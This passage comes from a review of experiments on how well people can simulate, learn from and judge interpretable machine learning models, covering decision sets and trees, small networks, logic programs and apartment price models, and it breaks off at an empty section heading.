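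The type of question made a much bigger difference. In the 2019 experiment on model size, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question in the medical version, and under a fifth in the recipe version, even though guessing on a counterfactual question gave an even chance of being right. People appear to find it easier to work out a model's output for one case than to work out whether a change to the case would alter that output, even with the same rules on the screen.

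### When a name costs time

Participants were slower when the intermediate concepts had names, although both teams had expected them to be faster. Spelling out the combination each time saved 12 to 15 seconds per question in the first study and 8 to 13 in the second. Participants also tended to rate the spelled-out versions as easier to use, though this preference was less consistent.

This result suggests that naming a model's parts does not always help people understand it. Defining a concept such as "windy" shortens the rules that use it, but a participant had to find the definition, decide whether it applied, remember the result and then look for a rule that used it. When the researchers instead spelled out the combination of conditions within the rule, she could do all of this on one line. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer one long line to two short ones, or that the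 extra definitions made the rules harder to scan.

However, the design gave names very little chance to help. In the 2019 study, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and the next question was about a new alien with new preferences. Miller's "FBI" works as a single chunk because the reader has known it for years. A person who learned seconds ago that "windy" means coughing or checking the news has one more thing to look up and is distracted by the word's ordinary meaning.

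Naming a concept should help when people use the name often. Suppose the bank defines "secure" as having both savings and a home. In the two-rule version of the loan policy, an officer who reads "approve if secure" has to look up a definition that could have been written into the rule. If the bank had 40 rules about secure applicants, she could decide once whether an applicant was secure and then read 40 shorter rules. Lage and colleagues call for experiments in which the concepts are more familiar and used more often. In some other experiments, named concepts have helped people who were learning rules from a machine.

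A short name may also help someone who wants to describe everyone the bank approves, since they have to carry intermediate results from one step to the next. These tasks could not reveal this benefit because participants only had to advise one alien at a time, which never requires carrying results between steps.

### Trees, weighted sums and small networks

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of model other than decision sets. They recruited 1,000 people from Prolific, another website for paid online research. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs, as a linear model does, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In this study, the answer was "yes" if that number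 was at least 0.5.

The researchers trained these models on made-up data with two, three or five inputs, named with letters. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets, with blank boxes for the result of each multiplication and addition. The network's worksheet had a page for each layer. One network with just two inputs required 18 multiplications.

After a participant gave the output, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. The participant's earlier working stayed on the screen, but there were no blank boxes for redoing it. The table shows the results for the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and confirmed that they had tried to answer correctly.

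| Model | Correct on first input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time on each question, and on both a quarter of the time if the guesses were independent. So people were far from reliable even with a flow chart, though they did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models.

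People's results with the logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on the first input, which is not very surprising because the worksheets reduced both models to the same kind of arithmetic. The results did differ on the changed input, where people working with the network did not do significantly better than chance. Many people could carry out the network's calculation but could not tell how its output would respond to a small change. This is the study's most useful result for the composition criterion because it separates following the steps from seeing how the output depends on an input.

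In a logistic regression, if an input falls by 4, the weighted sum changes by 4 times that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. In a neural network, the same change passes through several neurons, which can amplify, cancel or block it.

Slack and colleagues print one of their network questions, in which the first input changes from −85 to −89. Each neuron in this network replaces a negative total with zero. The worksheet shows that the three neurons in the second layer had totals of −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so all three outputs were zero. The change pushes the second and third totals further below zero, and it leaves the first the same because that neuron's weights on the previous layer are all zero. All three outputs therefore stay at zero, and the answer is still "no". A person who noticed this could answer without redoing the 18 multiplications. Accuracy on the changed inputs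 was close to 50%, so few participants seem to have reasoned this way.

The study also tested whether the number of operations a computer performs on an input predicts how hard the model is for a person. In one tree, reaching an outcome five questions down took 17 operations, and reaching one ten questions down took 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, most clearly when working out the first output. The abstract reports that accuracy also fell, but the results show this clearly only for trees.

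Slack and colleagues' results make it hard to tell whether participants struggled with the networks because of the model type or the number of operations. The operation counts for the regressions and the networks did not overlap. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. The study included no tree or regression that required as many operations. It therefore can't test Lipton's suggestion that a compact network may be more transparent than an unwieldy linear model.

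### Tables and the depth of a question

The form in which people see a model matters too. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared three forms using an example from credit scoring. Their participants were business students who had not used any of the forms before. According to the summary in Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their speed, accuracy and confidence. The results favoured "single-hit" decision tables, in which every case matches exactly one entry. The loan policy looks like this as a single-hit table:

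| Employed | Savings of at least 50,000 | Owns a home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | approve |
| no | no | any | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |

In the decision set for the same policy, an employed homeowner with savings fits both rules, so a reader has to check that they do not conflict. A table avoids the need for this check. It also makes two models fairly easy to compare, since the reader can go through them row by row. Of the tasks in these studies, judging equivalence comes closest to the composition criterion, because two models are equivalent only if they agree on every possible case.

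The advantage of tables may not extend to larger models or other tasks. A table can need very many rows if the decision depends on many inputs at once. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games. They cite Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) as well, who found that people could describe part of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list.

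Piltaver and colleagues tested only decision trees and varied their shape. Their survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, including novices and experts in data analysis. In the main tasks, the trees had between 3 and 11 outcomes, and each question in a tree had two to four possible answers. Difficulty depended most on what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest outcome a person has to reach to answer a survey question. This mattered more than the number of outcomes or the depth of the whole tree.

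This agrees with Slack and colleagues' results for trees, and it supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the length of one calculation. But question depth doesn't fully measure difficulty. "Does the man with 62,000 and a rented flat get a loan?" and "Who gets a loan?" both have a depth of three in the loan tree, although the second requires a person to visit every outcome and combine the results.

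Piltaver and colleagues propose two better measures of how comprehensible a tree is. One adds up the depths of the outcomes, and the other adds up the number of branches along the paths to them. Both give some outcomes more weight than others. If the weights reflect how many applicants reach each outcome, a tree that settles most cases at its first question will count as easy even if a few applicants face many more questions.

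Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, had people help choose a model instead of relying on a formula for simplicity. They saw signs that different formulas suit different datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about using any single formula to judge whether a model is interpretable.

### Whether a larger model can be easier to understand

Several researchers have reported that larger models are sometimes easier to understand, which seems to contradict most of these results. Lage and colleagues cite Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson's *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability* (2011) as an example. In that study, 50 students compared pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning methods and said which was more understandable. They generally preferred trees to rules.

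Piltaver and colleagues describe the same study differently, reporting that complexity correlated negatively with understandability, so larger models were generally harder to understand. The two descriptions are compatible if a few larger models were easy to understand despite this trend. Even so, the study gives only weak support to the idea that larger models are easier to understand.

Allahyari and Lavesson asked people for their opinions of the models but didn't have them use the models for anything. A person may reasonably find a larger model more understandable if the smaller one leaves out something she considers important. A decision tree that uses only the applicant's age to decide on loans is very short, but a banker might find it baffling. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected experts to prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know over a smaller, more opaque one.

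In a small qualitative study, Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how much an explanation told people about a recommender system, and found that more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. The extra length was useful because it carried information people needed. When someone already has the whole model and only needs to work out one output, extra length mostly adds work. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), for instance, found that people were worse at simulating longer models of house prices.

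These findings therefore conflict much less than they seem to. Adding "savings make no difference to anyone with a job" to the loan policy gives an officer more to read before she decides a case, so she would be slower in an experiment that measures how long she takes to decide. The addition also gives her the answer to a question that applicants are likely to ask, so she would be more accurate in an experiment that tests her on such questions.

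In the 2019 alien study, participants' opinions agreed with their performance, as they gave worse ratings to the models that took them longer. But Lage and colleagues warn that participants may have disliked slow questions because of the pay, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

### Limits of the design

More than half of the people recruited for the 2019 alien study failed the practice questions or took too long. Lage and colleagues think this happened because they designed the tasks for experts. Excluding these people removed those who were rushing for the money, but also those who needed more training. The results therefore describe people who were already comfortable with logical rules and had about 20 minutes' practice. We can't infer from them how well a loan officer would do after a year with the same model, when she might well have learned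 to treat its intermediate concepts as chunks.

Invented domains make it possible to compare models without interference from what people already know. In ordinary use, however, people often inspect a model to check it against what they know. Lage and colleagues begin with a well-known example from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. Those patients died less often because doctors had been treating them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed less care would have been dangerous. A person has to know something about asthma to see that the rule is suspicious. Participants have no such knowledge about an invented alien, so they cannot judge whether a rule about when it wants spices is suspicious.

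The study by Slack and colleagues goes further by using only letters as inputs, which put its participants in the same position as the clerk with the lettered loan tree. The results are therefore only about simulatability, not decomposability.

All the models were small, with at most ten rules plus a few definitions, 11 outcomes or five inputs. In the 2019 study, each extra rule added about a second to the time people took. At that rate, a decision set with 5,000 rules would take 83 minutes, but there is no reason to expect the rate to hold for so many rules, and most people would presumably give up or make a mistake long before the end.

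A more serious difficulty is that the accuracy of people's calculations may not reflect how well they understand the model. The last step of the logistic regression worksheet asked participants to work out 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ), where t is the total from the previous steps, and to answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when t is zero or more. Anyone who understood the formula could have skipped the calculation and checked the sign of t, but a participant who typed the formula into a search engine, as the instructions suggested, would have scored just as well. Someone who knows exactly how the model works can also make a mistake when multiplying −2.42 by −85.

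Lage and colleagues propose that future studies could use simulation questions alone, because the different kinds of complexity had similar effects on simulation and on the harder tasks. That would save money, and it may be enough for comparing two versions of the same decision set. It would be a poor way to compare different types of model, because people simulated the logistic regression and the network about equally well but did worse with the network when an input changed. Even the counterfactual questions each concern one case and one change to it, so a participant could answer all 18 questions about the aliens correctly without working out which aliens can have dairy.

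## Experiments in which people learn rules from a machine

People who advised aliens or filled in worksheets could see the model throughout, so their answers are weak evidence of what they could use later without it. In a smaller group of experiments, people study rules that a machine has learned from examples and then apply them to new cases. One of these experiments also asked people to summarize what a whole set of rules does, which is closer to what the composition criterion requires.

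### Michie's three standards

In 1988 the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed three standards for learning systems, which are described in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues). A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong standard if a person can also understand those rules and their consequences. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) made this last standard testable by requiring that people perform better after studying the machine's rules than after studying only the examples it learned from.

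A neural network that predicts loan defaults better as it sees more past loans meets the weak standard. A program that prints a decision tree meets the strong one, even if the tree has a million questions. The program would meet the ultra-strong standard only if loan officers learned more from its tree than they could from the past loans alone.

Muggleton and colleagues work on inductive logic programming, in which a system searches for rules that imply all the positive examples it is given and none of the negative ones. These systems meet the strong standard automatically because they output rules. According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had yet documented a test of the ultra-strong standard on any system.

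### Studying first and answering afterwards

Their measure imitates school reading tests. They define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as the average accuracy with which the group can use it to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight" of it.

Someone who can see the program can answer by following it one line at a time, forgetting each line as she goes. Without it, she has to remember the program, and if it is longer than a few lines, she probably needs to find a shorter way of putting it. The measure therefore falls under the in-practice reading of the composition criterion, with stricter conditions than most users of a model face. However, a person could pass by memorising the rules word for word and running them in her head. The experiments were also more lenient than the definition, because the page with the first question showed the program again.

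Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, use a version of this measure that counts a person's mistakes on new cases. They distinguish it from whether a model agrees with what people know. In their example, a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone could learn this rule in seconds and apply it perfectly, so the model would count as highly comprehensible.

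### An invented predicate

A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is the father of". Suppose a system has to define "great-grandparent" using only the predicates "is the father of" and "is the mother of". Each of the three links from great-grandparent to child can be a father or a mother, so the definition needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. One is "X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is the father of U, U is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y", and the other seven replace "father" with "mother" in one or more of the three links.

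The system can avoid most of this by inventing a new predicate, which it might call p1:

- X is p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is p1 of U, U is p1 of Z, and Z is p1 of Y.

A person can see that p1 means "parent", although the machine doesn't label it that way. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable. By this measure, the eight rules without p1 have a length of 96, and the three rules with it have a length of 24. The saving grows with the number of generations. Defining an ancestor ten generations back would take 1,024 rules without p1 and three with it. For "grandparent", p1 reduces the length only from 36 to 21, and for "grandfather", which needs only two rules without it, p1 makes the program slightly longer.

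### What students could name

Schmid and colleagues tested these definitions on 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had all taken at least one semester of Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. (Muggleton and colleagues report the same experiment as the first of their two.) The students saw a family tree and four programs, each defining a relation called "p", which was in turn grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each student saw two of the programs with p1 and two without. Some students read about fathers, mothers and people with ordinary names, while others saw only codes such as "q1" and "q2".

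For each relation p, students answered five questions about whether p held between two particular people and two about which people it held for. They also had to give p a meaningful name, and p1 as well where it appeared.

| Relation | Students who named p correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Students who named p wrongly | Their average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
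| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Naming p is a better test of whether someone understands the whole program than any single question about the tree, because a correct name has to fit every case. For the first three relations, the students who got the name wrong still answered five or more of the seven questions correctly. Many people could evidently handle most cases without understanding the relation as a whole.

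Wrong names for "grandparent" were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" or "grandson", and wrong names for "ancestor" were typically too broad, such as "related". Most students who saw only codes still recognised a family relation, but some described only the structure, for instance that X and Y "are connected via an internode". The published scores cover names for p and do not show separately how many students recognised p1 as "parent". In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, some wrote their own names for both p and p1 beside the program before answering, without being told to. Thirteen of the 16 answered every question correctly.

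A mistake in the materials may partly explain why few students correctly named "grandfather". In both papers, the printed version with p1 defines X as a grandfather of Y if X is a parent of Y's father, which describes a paternal grandparent of either sex. If students saw the program in this form, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it.

Students who found the right name scored significantly higher, but this does not show that finding a name helps. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that being good at the questions might instead help people find the name. Telling students to think of a name before answering did not generally raise their scores, though the instruction could not ensure that they thought of the right one.

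Having p1 did not help students in general. It seemed to help only with great-grandparent, among students who saw codes and gave names last. They answered about 1.6 more questions correctly with p1 than without it, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09) and was one of many comparisons. Replacing codes with words such as "father" raised average scores for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". This comparison is the one needed for the lettered loan tree, since the structure of the program stays the same while its parts gain meanings. The result gives some support to the idea that meanings help even with questions about single cases.

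Students did worst on "ancestor", although its program has a length of only 30, or 27 with p1. The definition refers to itself, since X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y or a parent of an ancestor of Y. This is further evidence that a short description can be hard to use, but students always did "ancestor" last, so some may just have been tired.

### Rules that people could not find for themselves

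In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry. They divided 43 Osnabrück students into two groups. The 22 in the first group saw examples and tried to work out for themselves what made a reaction "exothermic". Only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions like those about the family tree. Guessing on the true/false questions alone would have earned a higher score on average, so presumably many students chose "don't know". After seeing the rules learned by Metagol, a logic programming system, these 21 students averaged 5.24.

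The second group's results rule out practice as the main explanation for these students' improvement. The group's 21 members did an unrelated task first and then saw the rules straight away. Their average of 4.33 was not significantly different from 5.24.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It meets their definition, but the test is fairly easy to pass. People who have read a rule ought to do better than people who had to guess it from examples, so a textbook would pass too. The result does show that a machine can produce a rule that trained students can use but fail to find themselves. Like the clerk with the lettered loan tree, the students could use the rule without knowing what its terms referred to.

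### When a machine's rules make people worse

People can also do worse after studying a correct rule than after studying examples alone. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found this with a simple game in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They had first tried noughts and crosses, but trials with undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

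The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which people are less likely to recognise. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, which correspond to the nine squares of the original game. A player wins by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource. Everyone first learned that a "pair" means two of the three places needed for a win, with the third still free.

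The machine had learned three rules.

- *To win in one move*, make a move that wins.
- *To win in two*, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent cannot win at once and can block only one pair.
- *To win in three*, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and that leaves you able to win in two after the block.

The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose initial play was about average. They chose moves in 15 positions, saw the correct answers in a training stage, and then faced rotated and reflected versions of the same positions. During training, half also saw explanations that applied the machine's rules to particular boards in words and pictures.

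The explanations made no significant difference to how well people found one-move wins, but they helped people find two-move wins (p = 0.028). For three-move wins, the two groups started at the same level, but the group with explanations got worse after seeing them (p = 0.005). Similar tests on nine students at the University of Bamberg showed no significant effect, which is unsurprising with so few people.

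Thirty of the online workers and 13 Bamberg students also described the strategy behind some of their moves. Even for two-move wins, only 2 of the 37 descriptions from online workers who had seen explanations stated the rule fully and clearly. Nobody in any group did so for three-move wins. So the explanations may have improved people's play without giving most of them a rule they could state.

### The cognitive window

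Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a range of complexity, set by two bounds, within which a machine's rules can help people.

One bound limits how much searching a person can do to learn a rule. Ai and colleagues assume that a learner considers possible programs and discards those that do not fit the examples. If each rule follows one of m templates, has at most j conditions, and draws on p predicates, the number of possible programs with n rules is

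(m × p¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ.

The calculation for the Island Game uses four templates, two predicates and two conditions, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. The theory predicts that if a group of people cannot search that many programs, the explanation will harm them, because they will learn only part of the strategy and make mistakes when they use it.

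The other bound concerns the effort of applying a rule once a person has learned it. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by adding up the symbols in every statement the person goes through while using the rule. A board counts as ten symbols, one for each of the nine squares and one for the board itself. They compare the total with the effort of solving the problem using as few basic concepts as possible. A rule that takes no less effort should not help. The rule for one-move wins describes what people would do anyway, so it saves no effort. The rule for two-move wins replaces imagining the opponent's replies with counting pairs.

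Ai and colleagues justify both bounds by the limits of working memory. They think that too long a search, or too many statements, will exceed those limits and cause errors. But they did not measure anyone's working memory, and their symbol count does not account for chunking. A board counts as ten symbols even for an expert who sees it as one familiar position. The count also treats finding the pairs as a single step, which is realistic only for people who can see them at a glance.

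The window fits the results for the three kinds of position, but this is a small test. Ai and colleagues estimated the search limit from participants' written descriptions, which covered at most about two rules for online workers and four for students. They noted that the strategy for three-move wins takes seven rules. They did not predict the limit in advance, and people can often do things they cannot describe. The harm might also have a simpler cause, such as a confusing explanation that distracted people from the examples. A better test would estimate the limit with one group and use it to predict which new rules will harm another group's performance.

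### Teaching one concept before another

Teaching people part of a long rule first may help if they can't learn it all at once. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which orders items by repeatedly combining short ordered lists into longer ones. For example, it turns 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 into the ordered pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3, merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, and then merges in 1–3.

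A machine that already has the concept of merging can define sorting with three rules instead of five. The formula for the Island Game gives about 980 billion possible five-rule programs with the two templates used here and five basic actions. Adding merging as a sixth action and reducing the number of rules to three leaves about 81 million. The number falls because having fewer rules to find far outweighs having one more option at each step.

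Online workers arranged fruit by weight using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Some learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort, while others learned to sort first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging that were based on the machine's rules. The analysis covered 79 people with similar scores on a reasoning test.

Those who learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (p = 0.001). The machine's explanations of its rules had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. The order of the lessons apparently helped, but the difference has another possible explanation. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned sorting first had a merging lesson between their sorting practice and the test, and may have forgotten some of what they had practised.

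Few people adopted merge sort itself. Ai and colleagues compared people's weighings with those of standard sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts resembling merge sort rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the test. Among those given explanations, it rose from zero to 2.5%, while the share resembling quick sort, which also divides the problem, rose from 17.5% to about 24%.

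### New concepts and familiar ones

These results seem to conflict with the alien experiments of Lage and colleagues, in which named intermediate concepts slowed people down. The difference probably depends largely on when people learned the concept and how much work it saved them.

| Concept | When people learned it | What it saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Windy" (aliens) | While answering the question | Repeating a short condition | Slower answers |
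| "Parent", shown as p1 | In childhood, but they had to recognise it | Five of eight rules for great-grandparent, less elsewhere | No general benefit |
| "Merging" | In an earlier lesson with practice | Two of five rules | Better sorting |

Someone who has practised merging can treat it as a single step, but someone who has only just learned "windy" cannot treat it that way. The results for "parent" suggest that familiarity with a concept is not enough. The students already knew the concept, but they first had to realise that p1 meant "parent", and using p1 shortened the program only a little for most of the relations.

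This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it directly. The alien studies measured how fast people answered with the rules in view, while the family and sorting studies measured accuracy. In a direct test, all participants would use the same set of rules containing a named concept. Half would learn the concept a day earlier, and the others would first see it in the rules. Both groups would also need a version of the rules without the name for comparison.

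### Small programs with exact answers

Testing people after they have studied a program can show whether an explanation adds anything to what they learn from examples, and whether it does harm. Neither result would appear in an experiment where people work out outputs by hand while following the rules on a screen. However, this kind of test still relies mainly on single cases and can miss a lot as a result, as the naming task shows.

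The programs were also tiny. The longest definition in the family experiment had eight rules, and the strategy that harmed people in the Island Game had seven. Every task had an exact answer that a short program could express in full, which is not true of predicting who will repay a loan. In the family experiment, the correct answer was always a relation that students already had a word for. Schmid and colleagues planned to study concepts that are new to people. These matter more for the composition criterion, because a bank's lending policy usually has no name for an officer to recognise, so she would have to put it together from its parts.

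## Whether people who can follow a model understand it or use it well

In the experiments described so far, people worked out a model's output or learned its rules. People who use a model at work usually get the output from a computer and have to decide whether to go along with it. A series of experiments on apartment prices found little evidence that people who can follow a model are better at this decision, trusting the model when it is reliable and noticing when it goes wrong.

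### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. This made four groups, and the first two experiments added a fifth group with no model. The two-input model was short enough to learn by heart:

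price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The predicted price of an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet is $840,000. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the two models also gave the same prediction for each apartment when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

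In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, a participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price herself. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

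| Task | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the model's prediction | Two inputs with visible weights, against the other three groups | Smaller errors (p < 0.001) | Smaller errors (p < 0.001) |
| Guess the model's prediction | Eight inputs with visible weights, against the other three groups | Larger errors (p < 0.001) | Larger errors (p < 0.001) |
| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | Two inputs with visible weights, against eight with hidden weights | No significant difference (p = 0.5) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
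| Depart from the model on the three-bathroom apartment | Visible weights, against hidden weights | Departed less (p = 0.003) | Departed less (p < 0.001) |

Seeing the weights helped people simulate the model only when it had few weights. The group that saw eight weights guessed the model's predictions least accurately, even though people with hidden weights could rely only on earlier predictions. This is further evidence that a model's size affects how well people can simulate it, since both models were plain weighted sums.

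Being able to simulate the model did not make people more willing to follow it. They would have done better on average by copying its predictions for the ordinary apartments, but those who saw the simple formula adjusted the predictions about as much as those who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely.

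The result for the three-bathroom apartment is more surprising, because people who could see why the model's price was so high corrected it less. For the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, participants who could see the model's weights estimated the price less accurately, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

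Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people and kept them from noticing the odd apartment. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Anchoring could have affected people who simulated the model accurately, since they had just written down a price that was too high.

In their third experiment, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. They moved their estimates about as far towards the simple visible model's predictions as towards the complex hidden one's, and seeing the weights no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Looking at each apartment first may have helped them notice what was unusual about it.

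The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-input model, and participants no longer had to guess its prediction. Half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights again corrected it less than those who could not (p < 0.001 for both unusual apartments). With the warning, the gap disappeared for one apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the other (p = 0.10).

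The effect persisted when nobody simulated the model's price, so anchoring on a simulated price can't be the whole explanation. The warning worked, which fits the idea that people had not noticed the odd layout. But "overload" seems a strong word for a formula with three numbers, and the weights may just have distracted people from the apartment. Or participants may have adopted the formula as their own way of pricing. In a pilot study, people who had seen the simple formula began to make first estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing them.

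Participants may still have understood the model. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the model's price for every apartment and see that each bathroom adds $350,000. To see the mistake, they must also notice that the formula ignores bedrooms, and know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers had done this when they designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights, and they remark that a hidden model would have made this harder. They were looking for a case where the model would fail, whereas the participants were pricing a series of apartments for a flat fee of at most $2.50.

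### Choosing the more accurate model

Someone might also read a model's parts to judge how accurate it is. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested this with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Two models predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. The one trained on Los Angeles listings was less accurate than the one trained on New York listings. Participants saw bar charts of the inputs that mattered most to each model and chose the model they thought was more accurate.

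Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of inputs shown in the charts, which ranged from 1 to 19, affected people's choices. The estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. They take this as a reason to doubt that simulatability is a good stand-in for interpretability in general.

However, the charts hardly helped anyone. A control group that saw bars of random length chose correctly 55% of the time. People who saw the weights of two kinds of linear model scored 51% and 54%, and those who saw the output of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, scored 62%. If a chart contains little that people can use, its length will not matter much. A model's accuracy also depends on the cases it is used on, so people cannot determine it by inspecting the model's parts alone. For example, a person can understand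 the three-question loan tree perfectly without knowing how many of the approved applicants repay.

### What people find plausible

People may also accept or reject a model because of how convincing it seems. Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, their measure of how well people can apply a model.

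To test whether shorter rules are more plausible, they showed people pairs of machine-learned rules that covered similar numbers of cases but mostly differed in length. For example, under one rule, a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. Under the other, it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The topics were familiar enough for participants to understand the rules, but they could not easily tell whether the rules were true. The table shows the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1.

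| Subject of the rules | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of living in cities | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | 0.84 |

People preferred the longer rules in two subject areas and had no clear preference in the other two. They can have good reasons for preferring a longer rule. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants, but a list that adds tusks, big ears and grey skin tells the reader much more about them. Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short.

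Some of the preference may come from errors of judgement. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, an extra condition can make a rule seem more believable by making its description more typical.

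People may also misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions that only people who read "and" in the logical sense could pass. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The new questions also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

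Participants in a third experiment were told how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They favoured rules with a higher success rate (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, a one-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance.

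These results concern only which rules people accept. The anise rule is much quicker to apply than its rival, whichever one people find more convincing. If a bank chose its lending rules by asking officers which ones seemed right, it could end up with rules that take longer to use and are based on very few past loans.

Prior knowledge also matters, which helps explain why Allahyari and Lavesson's study seemed to support both large and small models. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, students in the study found larger models more understandable when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, but smaller ones more understandable when it was contact lenses, which they were not.

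### Gist and verbatim detail

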